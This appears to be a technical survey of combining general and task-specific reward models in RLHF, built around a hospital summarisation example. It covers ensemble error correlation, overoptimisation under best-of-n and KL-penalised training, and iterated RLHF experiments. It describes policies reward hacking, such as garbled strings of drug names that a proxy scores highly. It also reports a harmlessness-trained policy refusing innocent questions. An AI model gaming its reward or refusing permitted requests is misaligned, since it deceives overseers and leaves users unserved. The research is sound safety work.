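Suppose that every model's error has variance σ², and that the errors of two models have an average correlation of ρ. The error of the mean score then has variance

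σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

The first term shrinks as J grows, but the second approaches ρσ². Dividing σ² by the whole expression gives the *effective number* of models,

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which is how many models with uncorrelated errors would give an equally accurate mean. Two models with an error correlation of 0.2 are worth 1.67 independent ones, and so are five models with a correlation of 0.5. However many models a developer adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand models are worth slightly less than two independent ones. A second model trained on different data may therefore be worth more than several trained on the same data.

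### How correlated are the errors in practice?

Most measurements come from language models prompted to act as judges, not from trained reward models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and scored them against the majority answer of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. On preference pairs from RewardBench, the equivalent number of independent judges was 2.0.

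Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that even 32 judges were worth only about two by this measure. The same panels were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people when measured by how well their votes reproduced the full spread of human answers. The effective number depends on what counts as an error.

Li and colleagues also took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with judges that ranked 15th or lower. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, because the strong judges the researchers removed had largely duplicated one another. A less accurate model can therefore improve a panel if its errors are different enough, though the researchers needed labelled examples to find these replacements.

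Afrin and Shihab estimated that four trained reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and pairs from a single family to about 1.1. These figures may be too low because the researchers measured errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all the models tested.

Some errors are likely to affect both general and task-specific reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' choices with people's on responses altered to contain a particular flaw. The reward models favoured jargon and vague statements considerably more often than people did. A reward model that a hospital trains for itself could have the same tendencies, especially if it starts from a similar pretrained network.

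### Why agreement is weak evidence

Disagreement can be measured as the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. If the models have the same offsets, its expected value is

σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J.

When two reward models have the same error variance σ², that variance equals the variance of their mean's error plus the variance of half the difference between their scores. Part of each model's error variance therefore appears as disagreement, and the rest remains in the mean. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.2, 40% appears as disagreement and 60% remains. At a correlation of 0.8, only 10% appears and 90% remains. If two pairs are made up of equally accurate models, the pair that agrees more has the less accurate mean.

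Models can also agree because they are both right. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to distinguish this from a shared error using the scores alone. If a function h(x, y) averages zero over the responses to a prompt, adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores, and therefore the differences between them, unchanged. But the shared error changes by h, which can be arbitrarily large on any particular response.

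The hospital's general model scored the fluent summary with one wrong dose 1.8, and its task-specific model scored it 1.7. These scores fit a true quality of 1.75, with each model off by 0.05, equally as well as a true quality of −1, with both models overrating the summary by about 2.75. A third reward model that made the same mistake would not help distinguish the two cases. That would take a doctor's check or a justified assumption about how the models' errors arise.

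### How optimisation magnifies errors

A small average error can still do harm, because optimisation seeks out the responses with the largest errors. Afrin and Shihab analyse best-of-n sampling with the mean score of an ensemble. They assume that the mean's error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. The expected *overstatement*, meaning the chosen response's score minus its true quality, is then at most

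b̄(x) + √(2v · log n),

where b̄ is the average of the models' offsets. The reasoning is short. The chosen response's error cannot exceed the largest of the n errors, and the expected value of that largest error is at most √(2v · log n). The expected loss of quality compared with the best of the n responses is at most twice this amount, since the models may overrate the chosen response and also underrate the best one.

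The limit on overstatement grows slowly because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. With v = 1 and no offset, it is 2.4 points for 16 responses and 4.7 for 65,536. Using two models with a correlation of 0.2 reduces v to 0.6 and lowers the limit by 23%, so choosing among 256 responses with the pair has the same limit as choosing among 28 with one model. The pair allows more optimisation for the same risk, but the risk still grows with the number of responses.

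These limits are loose. In simulations with normally distributed errors, average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit. Real errors may have heavier tails, in which case the limits do not apply.

The researchers also used real reward models to choose the best of 32 responses by two small language models. Moving from one reward model to four reduced overstatement by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. A developer who watches only the gap between proxy and gold reward could therefore overestimate how much an ensemble improves the choice of responses.

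Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the gold reward lost by training a policy on a proxy reward with a KL penalty. This loss depends on e^(error/β), where error is the proxy reward minus the gold reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty, so it can rise very steeply as β falls.

For example, suppose that 99% of the reference policy's summaries are sound, and their proxy and gold rewards are both 1. The other 1% are garbled, with a gold reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 2. If only β changes, the ideal policy for this proxy writes garbled summaries 3% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1.

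The same paper gives a guarantee for an ensemble of J reward models, assuming that their scores are bounded and that the models are independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. If the models are right on average, a policy trained on their mean score approaches the gold reward of a policy trained on the gold standard as J grows, and the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√J. If the models share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that their biased average would produce.

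This guarantee is of little use with only two models. With J = 2, averaging reduces the typical size of independent errors by 29%, and halving them would take four models. The bound on lost reward also contains a constant that can be as large as e^(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest absolute score. With B = 3, that is about 400 at β = 1 and about 10^27 at β = 0.1. More fundamentally, the theorem does not apply to a general and a task-specific model, because they are not draws from one distribution.

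Another argument in the paper does support using a second source of data. Suppose the hospital's doctors compared bulleted summaries only with other bulleted summaries, and paragraphs only with paragraphs. The reward model could then add any constant to the score of every bulleted summary without changing the Bradley-Terry loss. Unlike the offset b_j, this constant affects which response wins, because a policy can choose between the two formats. A reward model could therefore fit all the doctors' choices perfectly and still badly overrate one format. Public data that compare bullets with paragraphs could correct this if the doctors' taste in formats resembles the public's.

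### When one model is less accurate

The effective number can mislead when the models differ in accuracy. Suppose that, on summaries like those the doctors compared, the task-specific model's error has a variance of 1 and the general model's a variance of 4. With weight w on the general score, the combined error has variance

(1 − w)² + 4w² + 4ρ · w(1 − w).

Setting the slope to zero gives the best weight, w = (1 − 2ρ)/(5 − 4ρ).

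| Error correlation | Variance with equal weights | Best weight on the general model | Variance with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.125 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | −0.25 | 0.88 |

Equal weights do worse than the task-specific model alone in every row. When the errors are uncorrelated, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce the variance by a fifth. At a correlation of 0.5, adding the general model doesn't reduce the variance.

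The best weight for the general model is positive only if the correlation is below the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 1/2. Above that, it is negative. SLOP's calibration can also produce a negative weight, which would be unsafe in training.

For unequal models, Afrin and Shihab use a version of the effective number that equals 2 in the uncorrelated case with equal weights, as if the pair were ideal. It compares the pair with an average member, whose variance is 2.5, rather than with the better one. Kohli saw a similar effect in practice on one dataset, where the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the majority vote of all nine only 77.7%. A hospital should therefore compare a combined reward with its task-specific model alone, not with the average of the two.

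The best weights are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Weights calculated to minimise the variance picked a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems, compared with 10.0% for the plain mean and 7.5% for the single model that had looked best beforehand. Perfect selection would have done so for 36.7%. The differences between the rules were too small to separate from chance, partly because the language model that wrote the answers was weak. The plain mean did beat the average single model, by 2.8 percentage points. None of the five models had been trained for this task, so the test does not show how a task-specific model would compare.

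### Far from the training data

The variances in these calculations describe errors on a particular set of responses. For those responses, the general model seems to deserve a small role or none. But training changes the responses, and the general model may become more useful later, when the policy writes summaries unlike any that the doctors compared.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) gives some theoretical support for this. It proves that, for the type of reward model it studies, the error in a new domain is at most the error in the original domain plus a term that grows with the distance between the two domains. This is only an upper limit, so the error does not necessarily grow with distance.

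Suppose that after several rounds the variance of the task-specific model's error has risen from 1 to 9, while the general model's is still 4 and the errors are uncorrelated. The best weight on the general model is now 0.69 instead of 0.2, which gives the combined reward an error variance of 2.8. The old weights give 5.9, and the task-specific model alone gives 9. Equal weights, which were a mistake at the start, now give 3.25, close to the best.

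This example assumes that the general model remains accurate, which is uncertain if the hospital never retrains it. A developer can re-estimate the variances each round from gold scores for the latest policy's responses. A floor on each response's general score would also handle the change, since it takes effect only when that score is very low.

Variances also describe typical errors, while reward hacking depends on extreme ones. Two models might make similar small errors on ordinary summaries, but only one might give a high score to a string of drug names. The correlation would then understate the general model's value as a safeguard. Small errors could also be unrelated while large ones coincide, and measurements on the starting policy's responses cannot rule this out. Afrin and Shihab extend their limits to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors remain centred and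 well behaved throughout the search. They warn that repeated policy training can break this condition.

### When the models have different aims

So far, both models have been estimating a single quality, q. If the doctors and the public want different things, each model has its own. Apart from offsets, the gap between their scores is then

(q_task − q_general) + (ε_task − ε_general).

The first bracket is a real difference in aim and the second is a difference in error. The scores reveal only the total.

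Reward models with different aims can disagree on most comparisons. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) scored responses from a language model that had not been trained for either helpfulness or harmlessness. A helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model ranked only 26% of response pairs in the same order. Unrelated scores would agree on 50%, so the two models tended to rank responses in opposite orders. That system had several aims, and a hospital's two models would probably agree much more.

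The researchers also tested two reward models that look more like a general and a task-specific model. An open general reward model and a detector of unfaithful summaries agreed on 44% of pairs of Reddit post summaries, so one model's score was little help in predicting the other's. Changing the weights given to the two scores barely changed the trained policy's summaries. The choice of weights may therefore matter less when two aims are nearly unrelated than when they conflict.

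Different aims and errors can also contribute to the same disagreement. In the same study, policies trained mainly for harmlessness began refusing innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training scored these refusals high, but a second harmlessness model scored them low. Since both models were meant to measure the same thing, their disagreement pointed to an error in at least one. Comparing the first harmlessness model with only the helpfulness model could not have established this. A hospital could similarly train a second model on other doctors' choices to help distinguish its specialists' real preferences from the first model's mistakes.

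Even people judging the same pair of responses often disagree for good reasons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair, and found conflicting preferences in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. By their analysis, more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of the conflicts they examined by hand.

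Reward model scores largely hide disagreement between annotators. On a scale from 1 to 5, one of the models trained by Zhang and colleagues scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when they strongly favoured opposite responses. A large gap between a general and a task-specific score may therefore reflect two groups with different tastes, even if each model's scores look decisive.

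*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators have only weak views that depend on how the question is asked, and that some answers reflect no preference at all. If doctors were choosing almost at random between two acceptable summaries, a disagreement between the models about those summaries would not reveal a difference in aim or a clear error.

Telling a general judge what the task requires may not fully remove the difference. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) gave language-model judges an explicit criterion for choosing between responses. The judges could follow it, but they were less accurate when it went against the majority's preference. The general score may therefore still favour the majority's preference after a developer adds the doctors' instructions to the prompt.

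Conservative rules treat a difference in aim as an error. Suppose the hospital's policy writes a terse summary, which doctors value because it is quick to read, and a chatty one that suits public taste. Both models' scores are correct by their own standards. The terse summary has a general score of −0.6 and a task-specific score of 2.4, while the chatty one has scores of 0.9 and 0.7. The table uses λ = 0.5 for the disagreement penalty and sets the references and the floor at zero.

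| Rule | Terse summary | Chatty summary | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific model alone | 2.40 | 0.70 | Terse |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.80 | Terse |
| Worst case | −0.60 | 0.70 | Chatty |
| Uncertainty-weighted | −0.23 | 0.80 | Chatty |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −1.12 | −0.74 | Chatty |
| Task-specific score, with a floor on each general score | below floor | 0.70 | Chatty |

All four conservative rules reject the summary that the doctors want. They also reject the string of drug names, which had a general score of −1.5 and a task-specific score of 2.8. Both have a high task-specific score and a low general score. The rules therefore do the most harm where the doctors' judgement differs from the public's, which is also where the doctors' data are most valuable.

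A lower floor of −1 would do better in this example because it would admit the terse summary and still exclude the drug names. The hospital could set the floor by running the general model on summaries its doctors have already approved and choosing a value just below most of those scores. This works only if bad text scores lower on the general model than good but unusual text, which the hospital would have to check on real outputs.

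## Do combined reward models help over several rounds?

Weights, penalties and floors that suit the hospital's first policy may not suit its third, because each round of training changes the responses that the reward models score. Few experiments study several reward models over more than one round. The most thorough one combines models from successive rounds that all learned the same standard. Others use fixed scoring methods, signals from a commercial product, or different preferences one after another. These experiments give only indirect evidence about combining a general reward model with a task-specific one.

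### The loop and its three choices

Wolf and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of overoptimisation in iterated RLHF. They start with a supervised policy, a language model fine-tuned on example answers. Each round follows the usual loop, and each new reward model starts from the same network. Developers choose which preference data to use, how to combine the reward models trained so far, and which policy to start from.

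For the data, the options are to use only the latest pairs, to pool the pairs from every round, or to draw an equal share from each round so that the total stays constant. For the reward, developers can use the latest model alone, the mean of all the models' scores, the lowest score, or a single model with averaged weights. The new policy can start from the supervised policy, from the last round's policy, or from a point in between:

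θ_start(k) = (1 − η) · θ_start(k − 1) + η · θ_end(k − 1).

Here θ_start and θ_end are the policy's weights at the start and end of a round. Each round restarts from the supervised policy when η = 0 and continues from the previous one when η = 1.

The experiments ran for four rounds, each with new preferences on 1,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters provided the preferences and also evaluated the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions. The researchers ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

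They also made overoptimisation likely. Their KL penalty coefficient was 0.0001, a hundredth of what Coste and colleagues needed to prevent overoptimisation with ensembles, and they trained for 6,000 PPO steps per round instead of 3,000. Some policies moved more than 200 nats from their starting point. A developer who used a stronger penalty would probably see less damage in the first round, and so less improvement in later ones.

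### What changed over four rounds

In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold reward even at high KL, however the researchers combined the data. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

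Gao and colleagues' formula for iterated RLHF also predicts smaller gains with each round. For a fixed total distance d, a second round adds 0.69βd to the gold reward and a fourth adds 0.29βd. The formula matches this setup only loosely, because it assumes that each round continues from the previous one, whereas the best policies here restarted every time.

Pooling all the preference data gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round. This was partly because the pool was larger, covering 4,000 sets of preferences by the fourth round instead of 1,000. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 also avoided the first round's collapse, so the source of the pairs mattered too. This agrees with the controlled experiment by Bai and colleagues, in which labels on later policies' responses were more useful than the same number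 on early ones. Drawing an equal share from each round did slightly better than using only the latest data, and ensuring that every prompt appeared exactly once made little difference.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores. They rescaled both to the same mean and variance, then measured the distance between them using the maximum mean discrepancy. With pooled data, the discrepancy fell in every round as the policy's responses became more like those in the reward model's training data, then rose again at high KL. The reward models' accuracy therefore still varied within each round.

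A low discrepancy is weaker evidence than a high one because the statistic compares two collections of scores without matching them response by response. Two models could produce identical collections of scores and still rank the responses in opposite orders. In the fourth round, reward models trained only on the latest data had a consistently low discrepancy, yet they led to a lower gold reward than pooling did.

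Theory also doesn't guarantee that the loop will converge. A reward model is *performatively stable* if training a policy against it, labelling that policy's responses and retraining on them produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining is known to converge on such a model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's responses only slightly. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally breaks this condition.

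### Combining reward models from successive rounds

By the fourth round, a developer has four reward models. When each had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or their weights worked about as well as using the newest model alone, and less well than training one model on the pooled data. With 160 million parameters, averaging scores and worst-case optimisation improved more than the other methods and came close to training on the pooled data.

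Unlike a general and task-specific pair, the members of these ensembles all learned from the same gold model's labels and began as the same pretrained network. They differ mainly in which policy wrote the responses they were trained on, and only the newest was trained on responses from the latest policy. The older members have to extrapolate to those responses, so averaging can make the combined score less accurate than the newest member's. Larger models may extrapolate better, which would explain why they gained more from being combined.

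If the hospital's general model were never retrained, it would become outdated like the older members. The experiment suggests that an outdated reward model adds little when the newest one has learned the same standard from better examples. It does not show how much a general model would add by detecting faults that the doctors' comparisons never covered.

Based on these results, the hospital could sensibly start by keeping the doctors' comparisons from every round and training one task-specific model on all of them. This takes longer each round as the comparisons accumulate, but it doesn't require a second reward model while the policy is training. It assumes that the doctors' standards stay the same, as the gold model's did throughout these experiments.

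### Where each round starts

Restarting from the supervised policy was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Their responses had become less varied, so PPO had fewer alternatives to reinforce. The starting point made the difference, because policies that used the same data sampling method but restarted each time improved in every round.

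Starting from a point between the old and new weights gave steady improvement, more so with the larger reward models, but seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Restarting also limits progress, because each policy has to relearn what the previous one had learned and can change only as much as one round of training allows.

With restarts, a failed round can still be useful. Suppose the hospital's first policy ends up writing strings of drug names. When the doctors compare its outputs, they prefer any readable summary to a garbled one, so the next reward model learns to penalize repetition. The next policy then starts afresh and trains on this better reward. Repeated feedback from doctors can thus correct the fault that the general model was supposed to catch, as long as the failed policy still writes a few readable summaries for comparison.

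A general reward model may prevent a failure in the first round and save the doctors from reading hundreds of useless summaries, but its advantage could shrink as their feedback accumulates. Preventing an early failure would matter more for a hospital that continued training from each round's policy, since that policy might never recover from a bad start.

### Letting old reward models choose what people label

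An outside reward model can also select which responses people judge. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this over three rounds of summarisation training. Their setup, like the hospital's, has several fixed sources of reward alongside fresh feedback on the task, but the fixed sources never contribute to the score that the policy is trained to raise.

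The theory concerns *coverage*, which measures how often one policy writes the responses that another favours. If π* is the best policy, its coverage by a policy π is

Cov = E[π*(y|x)/π(y|x)],

averaged over responses from π*. Lower is better, and identical policies score 1. If π* writes terse and chatty summaries equally often while π writes terse ones only 1% of the time, the figure is about 25. People judging π's responses would then see few examples of half of what they want.

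Huang and colleagues prove that

Cov ≤ 1 + κ · (J(π*) − J(π))/β,

where J is the usual RLHF objective, reward minus the KL penalty, and κ is a constant. A policy that scores nearly as well as the best one must therefore cover it well. Without a KL penalty this can fail, because two policies can earn almost equal rewards while never writing the same response. The result justifies collecting data with whichever available policy has the highest value.

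However, the bound is very loose. If rewards run from 0 to R, κ is roughly e^(2R/β), which is about 500 million for R = 1 and β = 0.1. Even for a policy whose value is within 0.01 of the best, the theorem then guarantees only a coverage figure below about 50 million. The theorem supports the direction of the strategy but gives little indication of how well it will work.

Their theoretical algorithm, *transfer policy optimisation* (TPO), spends part of its time on ordinary online learning. For the rest, it collects data with the most promising of several policies: one trained on each existing reward model, and one trained on all the feedback gathered so far. It estimates the values of the first group optimistically, so that it tries each of them, and the value of the last cautiously. Leaving out constants, the existing reward models provide most of the benefit until the number of labels reaches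 about

W²/Δ²,

where W is the number of existing models and Δ is how far the best of their policies falls short of π*. Halving that shortfall makes the early stage four times as long. After that, the policy trained on accumulated feedback takes over, because it keeps improving while the others stay as they are.

A simpler version using direct preference optimisation (DPO) made the experiments practical. DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The ideal policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β), so any policy implies a reward of β · log(π/π_ref), plus a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy to fit the labels.

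The policy was T5-small, a language model with 80 million parameters, which learned to summarise news articles from the XSum dataset. In each round it processed 10,000 articles as follows:

1. The policy writes 36 summaries of an article.
2. The algorithm picks one of four sources, which ranks 32 of the summaries and passes on its top four.
3. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters scores these four together with the four unranked summaries.
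4. The best and worst of the eight become a preference pair for DPO.

Two of the sources, ROUGE and BERTScore, measure similarity to a summary written by a person. The other two are the probabilities that larger T5 models assign to the text. The algorithm tracks how often the best of the eight summaries came from a source's four picks, and it favours sources that have done well or that it has seldom tried. If no source looks likely to supply the best summary more than 55% of the time, the algorithm goes back to ordinary sampling from the policy.

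The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's summary to each baseline's after the same number of rounds, with 95% confidence intervals over three seeds.

| Opponent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No existing sources | 52.1 ± 1.2% | 53.3 ± 1.6% | 54.0 ± 1.2% |
| Worst source only (ROUGE) | 53.1 ± 1.1% | 54.5 ± 1.3% | 53.3 ± 1.5% |
| Best source only (T5-large) | 49.5 ± 0.9% | 49.1 ± 0.4% | 50.6 ± 0.3% |

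Using existing sources gave a small but consistent advantage over fresh feedback alone. When two other training losses replaced DPO, the win rates against fresh feedback alone ranged from 51.6% to 55.3%. The algorithm did nearly as well as if the researchers had known from the start that T5-large was the best source. As the policy improved, responses selected using the sources won less often, and in the third round the algorithm switched mostly to ordinary sampling.

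At the hospital, the general model would rank several dozen draft summaries and pass the best few to the doctors. If it favoured a fluent summary that left out a changed dose, the doctors would mark that summary as the worse one, and the policy would learn to avoid it. The general model's mistake would take up some of the doctors' time but would not add a false reward. However, a general model used only to choose summaries for the doctors could not stop a policy from exploiting a task-specific reward model between batches of labels.

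How far the result carries over is uncertain. None of the four sources is a general preference model, and ROUGE and BERTScore need a human-written summary of the same text, which the hospital would not have for a new visit. The gold labels came from a general reward model used in place of people. The experiment shows that imperfect sources can speed up learning, but not whether they limit overoptimisation, because it measured win rates and did not track proxy and gold reward as the policy changed.

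### Choosing one fixed reward model for each batch

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) also uses existing reward models for labelling. In each of several rounds, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, one reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs with a form of DPO. The method chooses the reward model based on the prompts and each model's past performance on similar ones. People provide no new labels, and the reward models stay fixed.

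Over several rounds, averaging the reward models' scores did worse than choosing among the models, at least for a policy that handles many kinds of prompt. With Llama-3-8B as the policy, choosing gave an average accuracy on three reasoning datasets 2.7 percentage points higher than averaging did and 1.5 points higher than the best single reward model did. On open-ended requests, responses from the policy trained by choosing won 73% of comparisons against those from the policy trained by averaging, and 56% against those from the policy trained with the best single model. Training also took about half as long as with averaging.

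Nguyen and colleagues credit a reward model when the policy has a low training loss after learning from its rankings, which means the policy can easily tell the preferred responses from the rejected ones. But a reward model that always preferred the longer response could also earn credit, because its rankings would be easy to learn. The final comparison of open-ended responses corrected for length, but the method has no outside check on whether the chosen model is right, so a hospital would need its doctors to provide one.

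### Updating a reward model without new labels

An older method, MetaRM, might let the hospital adapt its downloaded general model without collecting new preferences from the public. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) noticed that as a policy changes, the reward model's scores for the policy's responses move closer together. MetaRM trains the reward model to spread those scores out again while still fitting the original preference pairs.

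For k responses s_1, …, s_k from the latest policy to one prompt, it measures the spread as

J = (2/k²) · Σ σ(|r(x, s_i) − r(x, s_j)|),

summed over all pairs of responses. Each training step first moves the reward model's weights a little in the direction that raises J. It then computes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the old pairs at these shifted weights, and uses the gradient to update the original weights. Roughly, this favours ways of learning the old preferences that also separate the new responses.

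The researchers repeated the cycle with Llama 2 7B, using PPO to train the policy. People compared each round's policy with the supervised policy. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that each round's policy won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 48 / 20 | 63 / 9 | 72 / 6 | 68 / 5 | not reported |
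| Helpful dialogue | 44 / 17 | 65 / 8 | 69 / 2 | 65 / 12 | not reported |
| Reddit summaries | 54 / 30 | 57 / 31 | 63 / 22 | 77 / 16 | 69 / 19 |

Results improved for three rounds in dialogue and four in summarisation, then declined. In the fourth round of dialogue training, the reward kept rising even though the text seemed to be getting worse, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the reward might no longer be reliable. The policies from the best rounds also outperformed one trained with ordinary PPO, but choosing the best of several rounds favours the method.

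The limit is unsurprising, because spreading scores apart does not show which response should score higher. If the old preference data doesn't cover a new kind of mistake, MetaRM can widen the gaps between the reward model's scores without making the model more accurate. It might keep a general model useful for a few rounds, but it can't replace labels on the policy's current outputs.

Some of those labels may be more useful for training the reward model than the policy. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) reserves a third of the data for updating the reward model. On two standard tests of open-ended responses, its policy still outperformed those of other iterative methods that used more data to train the policy.

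Wang and colleagues also used an ensemble to clean the preference labels before training. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged the margins by which the models scored the labelled winner above the loser. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the ensemble scored the loser higher. GPT-4's labels matched the original labels on 96% of the 500 test pairs with the highest margins but on only 16% of the 500 with the lowest. Reversing the labels of the most doubtful pairs, or giving those pairs less weight, made later PPO training more stable.

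This would be a risky way for the hospital to use its general model, because the model might flag the doctors' preference for terse summaries as a likely error. An ensemble trained only on doctors' comparisons would be a safer check, though it could still overrule a minority of specialists who had good reasons to disagree.

### What a policy forgets when preferences come one after another

A developer could train on general preferences in one round and task preferences in the next, rather than combine two rewards. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, studied what happens to the first set of preferences after the second round. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO in two stages, on two kinds of preference from the same dataset, and tried both orders. They used no separate reward model, so their results are evidence about drift in the policy, not in a reward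 model's accuracy.

They counted a test pair as correct if training had made the policy favour the preferred response more strongly than the original model did. A policy that had learned nothing would score 50%. The table shows this accuracy on the first kind of preference, before and after training on the second.

| Dataset | Trained first | Trained second | Accuracy on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
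| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | Honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% |
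| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Following instructions | 82.4% → 84.1% |

Overlapping preferences, such as honesty and following instructions, reinforced each other. A very clear preference, such as harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF, persisted through later training on a weaker one, but the weaker preferences lost about ten points when training moved on to a different preference. The order also affected the final result on HH-RLHF, where the policy reached 61.4% for harmlessness and 57.8% for helpfulness when trained on harmlessness first, but only 59.7% and 55.4% when trained on helpfulness first.

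Some of the damage did not show up in averages. When the policy was trained on harmlessness after helpfulness on HH-RLHF, its margin in favour of the better response grew on only 39% of the helpfulness pairs, and the largest losses were on pairs where it had been most confident. A hospital that checked only average quality could fail to notice that the policy had become worse at a particular kind of summary.

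The cause does not seem to be a direct conflict between the two kinds of training. Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage. The gradients were almost perpendicular in every setting, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028, so gradient surgery would have had almost nothing to remove. The researchers suggest gradual drift, differences in the strength of the preferences, or the absence of the earlier data as possible causes. They measured gradients only in a small set of added weights and on one fixed batch of examples, so conflicts elsewhere are possible.

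If the loss comes from leaving the earlier preferences out of later training, a combined reward has an advantage over alternating rounds because both standards influence every update. Mixing the earlier preferences back into later training might work just as well. The study did not train on both kinds of preferences at once, so the hospital can't use it to estimate how much of the loss a combined reward would prevent. It also used only one training run per setting, and it measured the probabilities of fixed responses, not what the policies would write.

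### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have tested whether several rounds of RLHF work better with both a general and a task-specific reward model than with either one alone. Llama 2 went through several rounds with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, but those models served different aims rather than learning the same task from different sources of data.

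*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing whether combined reward models help over several rounds, but does not settle the question. It describes 15 versions of a Meta chatbot model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward model learned from trained annotators' choices between responses, and smaller models predicted users' behaviour, such as whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up. The team found the behavioural signals noisy and ended up using only these two, to help select example responses for supervised training. The paper describes their use in reinforcement learning as an open question.

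Of the eight versions released after the public launch, seven increased users' engagement in week-long randomised tests. The exception was version 12, which reduced the amount of engagement among people who used the chatbots by 2.9%. The reward model preferred version 12's responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. The team concluded that the policy had overoptimised the reward, and now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

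This shows that many rounds of training with fresh feedback can keep improving a product's chosen measure. It doesn't show whether the extra reward models helped, because the team did not run the same rounds without them. Both kinds of reward model learned from the same chatbot, so neither was general. Engagement is also a questionable measure of success, since people can spend more time on a conversation without being better off. The team used general data in the policy's training instead, mixing in Llama 3.1's general training examples to preserve the policy's broader abilities.

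A direct test would compare at least the following rewards, with the same number of new task-specific labels in each round.

| Reward | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Task-specific model alone, retrained on all rounds' data | The baseline |
| One task-specific model of twice the size | Whether the pair beats a larger single model |
| Two task-specific models with separate pretraining, averaged | Whether any second model would do |
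| Task-specific model and unchanged general model, averaged | What general data add |
| The same pair, with a floor on each general score | Whether the rule for combining them matters |
| The same pair, with the general model updated each round | Whether an unchanged general model becomes a weak point |
| One model trained on both kinds of data | Whether two separate models are needed |

The simulation would need two gold models, one for specialists and one for the public. Wolf and colleagues used a single gold model, so their setup cannot represent real differences between what the two groups want. With two, researchers could vary how often the gold models agree and see when the general reward model stops being a safeguard and starts pulling the policy away from the specialists' standard. They would use the specialists' gold model to score the final policies on the task and the public's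 to check that the outputs remained readable.

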